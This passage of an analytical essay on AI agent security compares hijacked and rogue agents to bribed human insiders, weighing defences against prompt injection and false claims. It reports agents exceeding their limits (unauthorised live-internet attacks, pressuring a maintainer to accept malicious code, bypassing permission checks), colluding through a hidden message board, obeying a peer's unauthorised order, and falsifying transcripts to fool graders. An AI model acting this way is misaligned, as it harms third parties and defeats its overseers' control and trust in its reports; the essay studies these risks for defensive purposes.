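Under the guidance, organisations should assume that agents may behave unexpectedly, and put "resilience, reversibility and risk containment" ahead of efficiency. TinyFish, which builds AI agents for the web, took this to mean that organisations should plan for recovery because nobody can yet certify an agent as safe. That seems right, given how badly published defences did against adaptive attackers. Owners should therefore judge a defence partly by what happens after it fails.

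Suppose a thief wants a company's AI support agent to change the email address on someone else's account, so that the thief can reset the password. The thief could claim in the support chat to be the customer and to have lost access to the old address, or could hide instructions in a document attached to a complaint, which the agent would read while handling the complaint. The usual defences work quite differently against these two attacks.

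| Defence | False claim in the chat | Hidden text in an attachment | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training the model | Helps a little | Helps a lot | Can turn away honest customers |
| Keeping outside text away from decisions | No help | Stops most attacks | The agent can't do some tasks |
| Narrow, short-lived permissions | Can stop it, or limit the damage | Can stop it, or limit the damage | Less help for people who can't log in |
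| Check by the account system | Stops it | Stops it | Needs another route for people who lost their old email |
| Confirmation by a person | Depends on who confirms | Depends on who confirms | Delay and staff time |

### Training and filters

Developers can train a model on examples of attacks so that it learns to ignore them. Google DeepMind (2025) used automated attacks to create many realistic cases with hidden text containing requests for private information, then trained Gemini to carry on with the user's original request. Attacks succeeded less often after the training, and Gemini did about as well as before on normal tasks.

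Training should help a model resist the attachment, because a document that tells a support agent to change an account is suspicious in itself. The false claim is harder to train against, because a model that learned to refuse it would also refuse honest customers who have lost an email account.

Companies also add filters. Anthropic checks the results of an agent's tools for hidden instructions before the agent acts on them, and a separate classifier can then block dangerous actions. If each filter missed 10% of attacks, and their errors were independent, only 1% would get past both. But a convincing request to update a customer's details might look normal to both, in which case nearly all such attacks would get through. For Opus 4.6 operating a computer, safeguards reduced attackers' success rate after 200 attempts from 78.6% to 57.1%, which is still far too high for an agent that controls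 people's accounts.

These measures also need updating, because attackers find new methods. Google combines training with several other layers of protection for Gemini. It collects new attacks from its own staff and outside researchers, and changes its defences in response. A small company that buys an agent and leaves it running for a year may not benefit from this work.

### Keeping outside text away from decisions

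A developer can instead design the agent so that text from outsiders never determines which actions it takes. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) describes a system called CaMeL that does this with two models. One receives only the user's request and writes a short program for carrying it out. The other reads emails and documents, but can't use tools and can only return information, such as a date or an address. Ordinary software runs the program, tracks where each piece of information came from, and blocks it from being sent anywhere the rules forbid.

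If an employee asks such an agent to summarise the complaint, the program has no step for changing an account. The hidden instructions can make the summary wrong, but they can't add that step. This guarantee is stronger than training can give, because it doesn't depend on the model recognising the attack.

CaMeL solved 77% of the tasks in a standard test, compared with 84% for an agent without the defence. The lost tasks tend to be those where the agent must read something before it knows what to do next. For example, an agent can't easily plan ahead if the employee says "do whatever this customer's letter asks". Support work has many such tasks, so CaMeL may reduce the share of tasks solved by more there than in the test.

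The design also doesn't help against the false claim in the chat, because the thief's message is itself the request, so the system lets it influence decisions. If an employee asks the agent to update an account using the address in an attached form, a forged form will also work unless the software restricts where new addresses can come from.

### Permissions and checks outside the model

An agent can't misuse a permission it doesn't have. The company could give the support agent access only to the account of a customer who has logged in, and end that access after ten minutes. The thief in the chat hasn't logged in, so the agent can't change the account, whatever the thief says. Hidden text in a customer's complaint could still affect that customer's account, but no others. Hardy's solution for the compiler was similar.

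The customers who lose out are those who can't log in, and they are the people most likely to ask for help. A company that lets its agent help them anyway, as Meta did, can still limit the number of changes. If Meta had capped resets to new addresses at 50 a day, attackers could have made at most about 2,200 between 17 April and 31 May, compared with the 20,225 it reported. But honest users would have had to wait for one of the 50 resets, and attackers could have used them all up every morning.

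The account system can also check the request. Before it changes an email address, it can send a code to the old address and require someone to enter it. The agent can explain this step to the customer but can't skip it. Even if the thief persuades the agent to submit the change, the system will reject it without the code.

The check has to run somewhere the agent can't change it. Anthropic found rare cases in which the model behind Fable 5.1 worked around a broken permission check, and very rare ones in which it started other agents with their checks turned off. These happened in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs Anthropic monitored, and the model was trying to finish the user's task. A hijacked agent might do the same to finish an attacker's task.

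As with SIM swaps, customers who have really lost access need an exception, and the thief will try to use it. The company can accept the request but delay the change for three days, while the system sends warnings to the old address and to the customer's phone. The real owner can then cancel the change. This follows the agencies' advice about reversibility, since the company doesn't have to know immediately who is telling the truth. An honest customer has to wait three days, and a thief can still succeed if the owner doesn't see the warnings.

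### Asking a person

The company could require a person to confirm each change, but the request has to go to the account's owner through a channel the thief doesn't control, such as an app where the owner is already logged in. Many agents ask "the user" to approve an action, which wouldn't help here because the user in the support chat is the thief.

If the company can't reach the owner that way, an employee could decide. Suppose the company gets 10,000 requests a day to change an email address, and each takes two minutes to review. Reviewing them all would take 333 hours a day, or about 42 full-time employees, and the company probably bought the agent to avoid hiring them. If the system sends an employee only the riskiest 2%, the reviews take less than seven hours a day, but a thief can avoid review by making the request look ordinary enough.

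Reviewers also get used to approving things. If ten of the 10,000 requests are fraudulent, an employee who reviews them all will see about a thousand honest ones for each fraudulent one. Most people would stop reading carefully long before they had seen a thousand. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, now runs by default in a mode that relies on automatic checks. This spares users many interruptions, but it also means that nobody looks at most actions before the agent takes them.

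A reviewer needs independent information to do better than the agent. A reviewer who sees only the agent's summary, "customer has lost access to old email and confirmed identity", can't tell that the confirmation was a lie. A screen that shows when the account last changed, where the request came from and whether the owner has logged in that day gives them a chance of noticing. A month without a reported theft is weak evidence of reliability if the thieves' requests look just like the honest ones. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) similarly warns that seeing no failures in its alignment tests doesn't establish that a model is reliable in other settings.

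## How far the human cases are a guide to AI agents

The bribed and deceived employees, together with the thefts through Meta's assistant, suggest a general argument about AI agents:

1. Attackers look for the cheapest route to the authority they need.
2. AI agents increasingly hold such authority.
3. Outsiders can influence what AI agents do.
4. So outsiders can seriously misuse an agent's access even if the agent has no aims of its own.

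An outsider who can influence an AI agent could misuse whatever authority the agent holds, regardless of which methods attackers usually prefer. Attackers' preference for easy methods is a reason to expect them to try.

### Objections to each step

Attackers don't always choose the cheapest method. Kriuchkov flew to the United States and offered $1 million for something his gang could perhaps have attempted from Russia. Criminals also tend to use methods they know, and many would find it easier to buy a stolen password than to study a company's AI agent. But the argument can hold even if some attackers don't compare costs, because attackers copy cheap methods, as happened with the trick used on Meta's assistant.

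The objection to the second step is that most agents can read things but not change them. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix et al., 2026) gives examples of AI access in the US military. AI models now run on classified networks, the military's GenAI.mil service has more than 1.3 million users, and agents that staff build there may work with the military's most sensitive unclassified data. Much of this is access without authority to change anything, and the number of users doesn't show what any agent may do. Still, access alone was enough for the thefts from Coinbase's customers, and Meta's assistant also had authority to make changes. Owners can limit an agent's permissions, but an agent that can't change anything can't do much of the work people want from it. The second step is therefore strong for support and coding agents and weak for agents that only draft text.

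Agents are also getting harder to influence. Attacks on the best model in Gray Swan's 2026 tests rarely succeeded, but attackers who adapt to a model succeed much more often. The premise that outsiders can influence agents depends on technology more than the other premises do. If somebody builds an agent that outsiders can't steer, the argument won't apply to it.

Even if a company tests an agent for hidden aims and finds none, it can't conclude that the agent can safely have the customer database. The phone-company clerks had no plan to steal anyone's savings until a recruiter messaged them. People who worry about rogue agents don't deny that outsiders can hijack one, so this may seem obvious, but it is useful to a company deciding what access to give an agent that has passed such a test.

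*We Need to Talk About the Insider Risk from AI*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, describes the management of human insiders as an underdeveloped field in which many practices have little solid evidence behind them. This is a reason to be careful about copying those practices for AI. It weakens the argument less, because the argument relies on outsiders having recruited insiders, not on any particular way of stopping them.

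### Misuse without an outsider

Serious misuse doesn't require an outsider either. In July 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing whether agents could break into simulated computer networks, in 122 runs with seven models. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, in 10 of those runs an agent took unauthorised action on the live internet, aimed at real people and organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

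The ten runs are 8% of the total. Nine were apparently by Mythos 5, or 21% of its 43 runs, compared with one of GPT-5.6 Sol's 35. These rates don't apply to ordinary use, because AISI had given the agents internet access, switched off the developers' filters against hacking, and not told the agents to avoid deceiving people. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also made the task look impossible by permitted means, though agents misbehaved in some runs without that mistake. The 19 actions weren't independent, since most came from one agent's sustained effort, and later agents reused accounts left by an earlier one.

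In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers and used several invented identities to press one maintainer to approve the code. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm. The agent acted as the recruiter in this case, trying to deceive an insider into using authority that the agent lacked. According to Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, AISI considered this its clearest example of an agent using sustained, potentially deceptive behaviour against a real person without specific instructions. AISI isn't sure when the agent understood that its actions were real.

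In a larger incident the same month, agents in an OpenAI hacking test found a way to leave each other messages, although they were supposed to work separately. They reached the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls this evidence that agents can take dangerous actions "that no human directed". Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 joined the attack. Many had impossible tasks and were trying to learn how to fool the program that would score them. They were wrong about how OpenAI scored the test, and the break-in didn't improve their results.

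OpenAI had run these agents without many of the protections it gives customers. It later found that using ChatGPT's usual instructions and surrounding software could reduce its models' tendency to attack infrastructure in this test more than 100-fold. OpenAI also reported that its models had exceeded the intended limits of tests at two outside partners, one of which may be AISI.

These agents don't fully fit the definition of a rogue agent, which requires an agent to have its own aims. AISI's agent was trying to finish the task AISI had set, like an employee who bribes an official to win a contract for the firm by a method the firm didn't choose. Some of OpenAI's agents went further and stopped working on their own tasks to collect access for the group. Whether an agent is pursuing its owner's goal or its own affects how to prevent a break-in, though it may not matter to the victim. An owner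 can train an overeager agent to stop and report that a task is impossible, as OpenAI now does, but this would do little about an agent that wanted the access for itself.

### How agents differ from employees

Pistillo and colleagues call the insider risk from AI models "functionally indistinguishable" from the human kind. They point out that American definitions of insider risk already cover harm that an insider causes unwittingly. *I'm Sorry Dave* (2025), an article on personnel security, similarly argues that a standard definition of insider risk works for AI once "entity" replaces "person". But that definition involves betraying trust, which suits a rogue agent better than one that a stranger has deceived.

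A co-opted AI agent may well do the same harm as a co-opted person, such as leaking a file, but the causes differ. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, argue that AI agents combine the difficulties of insider and outsider threats. Companies give insiders broad access but have few enough of them to supervise, and they give the far more numerous outsiders very little access. An agent can have an employee's access and act on a scale that overwhelms human reviewers.

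Several differences make agents easier to misuse than employees. An agent has no wage, career or fear of prison, so penalties don't deter it. It may also fail to report an attempt to recruit it. The Tesla employee told a manager about Kriuchkov's offer, but most of the agents at OpenAI that refused to join the attack seem to have done nothing further. A few tried to stop others from moving private data, but OpenAI doesn't mention any that alerted a person. An owner can give agents a way to raise an alarm, but also has to teach them when to use it.

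Copies of an AI agent also share its weaknesses. Redwood Research's *What's worse, spies or schemers?* compares employees who secretly work against an AI company with AI models that do so. Spies are very unlikely to make up even 10% of a company's staff, so a randomly chosen colleague will probably be an honest reviewer. But if a model is working against its owner in one place, the copy that reviews its work may well be doing the same.

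The same problem arises with deception. Suppose an agent accepts 1% of false requests of a certain kind. If an unrelated reviewer also missed 1% of them, only 1 in 10,000 would get past both. But if the reviewer were a copy of the agent and missed 60% of the requests that the agent had accepted, 60 in 10,000 would get past both.

Events at OpenAI are consistent with this. Wijk and colleagues found that over 90% of the 533 agents active on the message board at the height of the attack quickly joined it, and about 95% of the agents involved were copies of one model. It is hard to imagine 90% of a company's employees joining such an attack. But the agents also had similar tasks and read the same messages, so the figure doesn't show how much being copies mattered.

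A copy of an agent can still be a useful reviewer if it sees different information than the agent does. If hidden text in an email has hijacked the agent, a copy that sees only the proposed action and the owner's original request never receives that text. Withholding the email doesn't work when the reviewer needs to read it to judge the action. It also doesn't help when the model itself has a harmful aim, because the copy would have that aim too.

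Other differences favour the agent's owner. An agent has no debts, affairs or sick relatives for a recruiter to exploit. The nearest equivalent may be a task it can't finish. In OpenAI's test, its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An outsider who offers a stuck agent a way to finish might therefore find it as receptive as an employee with unpaid bills, though nobody appears to have tested this.

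Agents also lack bodies. Fahd paid AT&T employees to plug in wireless equipment, and Kriuchkov suggested using a USB stick. An agent would have to persuade a person to plug in either one.

An owner can record everything an AI agent reads and writes, whereas an employee can meet a recruiter unobserved in a bar. But somebody has to act on the records. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, and that the staff on call decided the test didn't need to stop. OpenAI believes its system for monitoring models' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in, but that system wasn't running on these tests. The records may also be unreliable. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts. The falsifications they found were small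 trials, intended to fool the scoring program and not a human investigator, but they could have missed subtler ones.

Finally, a company can correct every copy of its model at once. Catching one corrupt employee, by contrast, may reveal nothing about the others. Redwood Research notes that catching a model even once could help enormously, because the company can then run experiments on it. The company can also offer the model the same fake bribe thousands of times, erasing its memory after each attempt, whereas an employee would soon become suspicious.

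The correction has to address the cause, though. In early July OpenAI rebuilt the system its agents had been using as a message board, and the rebuild deleted their messages. Within days of the tests restarting, other agents had built a new board.

### The bribe calculation without a bribe

Most of what deters an employee from taking a bribe has no counterpart in a hijacked agent, but the terms that describe the attacker's side still apply.

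| Term | For an employee | For a hijacked agent |
|---|---|---|
| Bribe, b | What the recruiter pays | Usually nothing; the attacker pays to write and send attacks |
| Belief that the money will arrive, q | Lowers the value of an offer | Disappears, unless the attacker offers help with the task |
| Job and penalty, W and F | Deter the employee | Disappear |
| Chance of getting caught, p | Deters the employee | Can still deter the attacker |
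| Unwillingness, m | Raises the price | Becomes resistance, which tests measure as a success rate |
| Chance of a report, r | Makes approaches risky | Depends on whether the owner has built an alarm |
| Value of the access | Limits what a recruiter will pay | Limits what an attacker will spend |

What remains is a simpler condition. If one attempt succeeds with probability s, success is worth V to the attacker, and an attempt costs c, including the risk of arrest, then attacking pays when

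s × V > c

Suppose an account is worth $200 to a thief and each attempt costs 10 cents. The attack pays if more than 0.05% of attempts succeed, so an agent that complies 0.1% of the time is still worth attacking. If the owner limits the agent's permissions so that success is worth only $50, the thief needs a success rate above 0.2%, and attacking the same agent loses money. Narrower permissions protect against a hijacked agent for the same reason they protect against a bribed clerk. Higher pay and longer prison sentences for insiders have no equivalent for agents.

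The condition doesn't apply to a rogue agent, because no attacker is comparing costs. Narrower permissions still limit the damage the agent can do, but they don't deter it from trying.

### Hijacked and rogue agents compared

| | Hijacked agent | Rogue agent |
|---|---|---|
| Origin of the aim | An outsider's message, file or false claim | Training, or habits the agent develops in use |
| Persistence | Usually ends with the conversation, unless the agent saves the text in its memory | Can return in any conversation and any copy |
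| Warning signs | Unusual action soon after reading outside text; a stranger benefits | Similar behaviour on unrelated tasks; attempts to gain access or hide actions |
| Remedy | Remove the text, block the outsider, limit what outside text can affect | Stop all copies, withdraw their permissions, retrain or replace the model |

When an AI agent misbehaves, its owner can check whether outside text was the cause by running the task again without that text, which an employer can't do with an employee. If the agent then behaves normally, the text was probably responsible. If it still misbehaves, blocking the outsider won't solve the problem. A single repeat proves little because agents don't respond identically each time, but the owner can repeat the task hundreds of times.

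*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) calls an agent an "agentic insider threat" if its training leads it to act against its owner's intentions, with no outside adversary involved. The survey describes the threat as persistent and says it may develop gradually during use or lie dormant until something triggers it. It also argues that no test before deployment can detect such an agent, because by definition the agent behaves well in tests and misbehaves only afterwards. That is true of agents that fit the definition, but other agents with harmful tendencies can be detected in tests, as AISI's and OpenAI's were.

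According to the survey, the most dangerous human insiders are those who have absorbed a slightly wrong version of the organisation's goals, rather than those whom outsiders coerce. The cases of theft don't support this, since there is no sign that the bribed employees misunderstood their employers' goals. The claim is more plausible for an agent that runs unsupervised for months, because a small error in its goals could affect thousands of decisions before anyone noticed.

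### Cases on the boundary

Some agents have a harmful tendency that appears only when an outsider triggers it. Suppose a coding agent tends to cheat when it can't finish a task, and its owner doesn't know. An outsider sends in a bug report that nobody could resolve honestly, along with a link to a tool that supposedly gets around the problem. The agent installs the tool, which copies the company's files to the outsider.

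By definition this is a hijacked agent, but the outsider only triggered a tendency that came from training. The human equivalent is a resentful employee who does nothing until a recruiter calls. That employee is a co-opted insider, but catching the recruiter doesn't remove the resentment. The agent's owner should block the outsider and also test the agent on other impossible tasks. If it cheats on those too, the model needs the same treatment as a rogue agent, even though this incident counts as a hijacking.

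The outsider may also be an AI. Gekker and colleagues include this possibility in their description of attackers, and one of AISI's agents came close to it when it tried to plant instructions where it expected other people's AI systems to find and follow them. If a stranger's coding agent had obeyed, it would have been hijacked in the ordinary sense, even though no human had chosen it as a target. Its owner would need the same defences against an AI attacker as against a human one.

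Agents that steer each other inside one company are harder to classify. One of OpenAI's agents recognised that it shouldn't run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, and paused. Another agent then wrote "GO" on the message board and set a six-minute deadline. The first agent treated this as authorisation and continued, although its peer had no right to give the order. This resembles an employee obeying a colleague who pretends to speak for the boss.

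The agent that obeyed looks hijacked when considered alone, but the agents as a group look rogue because no person was directing them. OpenAI suspects that the unauthorised communication came from training in which agents legitimately worked together. It is now training models to distrust instructions from anyone without the authority to give them, which should also help against human attackers.

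### A safety case that left outsiders out

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) presents one for a fictional company, RobotCorp, that wants an AI agent to write code for robots working alongside people. The paper concentrates on the danger of the agent secretly pursuing an aim that RobotCorp didn't intend.

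The safety case sets a limit of 1 in 10,000 on the chance of unacceptable harm over three months. A quarter of that limit is for mistakes and a quarter is for secret aims, both without human malice. The other half is for harm involving human malice, which belongs to a separate safety case outside the project.

Barrett and colleagues compared their work with NPSA's guidance on human insiders. Both treated sabotage as important. But the RobotCorp case paid little attention to leaks of commercial secrets, and didn't consider that the agent might influence employees or give an outside party access to RobotCorp's systems and data. The researchers thought leaving misuse to another document was reasonable for a research exercise, but that in a real company it might mean the company had failed to choose the right risks.

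This single, unfinished case about an invented company shows how easily the gap can arise, but not how often real safety cases have it. If the team studying the agent assumes that other people handle attackers, and those people assume that the agent is safe, both documents can look complete even though neither covers a hijacked agent. RobotCorp's rule is to assign a harm with several causes to the dominant one, but Barrett and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't tested this rule on mixed cases. The coding agent that cheats when an outsider gives it an impossible task would be a good test.

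A company that borrowed only from the guidance on human insiders might also miss a useful assumption. NPSA considers motivation necessary for a deliberate insider event. The RobotCorp case barely covers motivation, because it assumes that the agent already has a harmful aim and examines whether the controls would stop it. This assumption is less useful for deciding whom to keep away from the agent, but it helps in designing controls, because a control that works against a determined agent should usually work against a deceived one.

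### Which danger deserves priority

The case for starting with hijacked agents is that people are already using them to steal, as they did at Meta. Defending against hijacking also doesn't require settling whether AI models have aims. Most of the known incidents without an outsider happened in tests with reduced safeguards, and Pistillo and colleagues accept that a model that behaves harmfully in artificial tests won't necessarily do so in use.

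Pistillo and colleagues nevertheless want the American government to give more attention to agents whose aims differ from their owner's. Most official insider programmes cover only people, so an agency may vet and monitor a clerk but have no such programme for a model that reads the same files. The researchers recommend testing models in the settings where they will work, monitoring them continuously, and adding controls that hold even if a model evades the tests and monitoring. Other reasons to put rogue agents first are that blocking outsiders doesn't help against them, every copy may have the same aim, and a more capable model might hide its aim better.

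Redwood Research used rough estimates to compare human spies in AI companies with models that secretly scheme. It put about 80% on the argument that foreign governments will try to steal the technology and about 25% on the argument that models will scheme, but considered schemers the worse problem if they appear. If those figures are treated as the chances of each problem, scheming deserves more attention when it would do more than 3.2 times as much damage as spying. People who agree about which danger is more likely can therefore still disagree about which to work on. The spies in this comparison are employees, not hijacked agents, so these estimates can't settle how far the human cases are a guide to AI agents.

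The choice is less stark in practice, because many of the same measures help with both. Gekker and colleagues expect that the vast majority of work on agents that attack at someone's direction would also help with agents that attack undirected. Some of these researchers disclose that they work for companies that sell AI security services, and they would gain if organisations took their advice. But the overlap is easy to verify, because monitoring that can halt the agent, checks that it can't alter, and narrow permissions all work even if nobody knows where a harmful aim came from.

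Beyond those measures, priorities should depend on who deploys the agent and what it can do. A shop whose agent answers customers and issues refunds should first make sure that a stranger can't talk it into a refund, since strangers will try. An AI company that gives a new model wide access to its own research systems faces fewer strangers but has much less experience of how the model behaves. It should spend at least as much effort on what the model might do unprompted as on manipulation by outsiders, and shouldn't rely on copies of that model to check its work.
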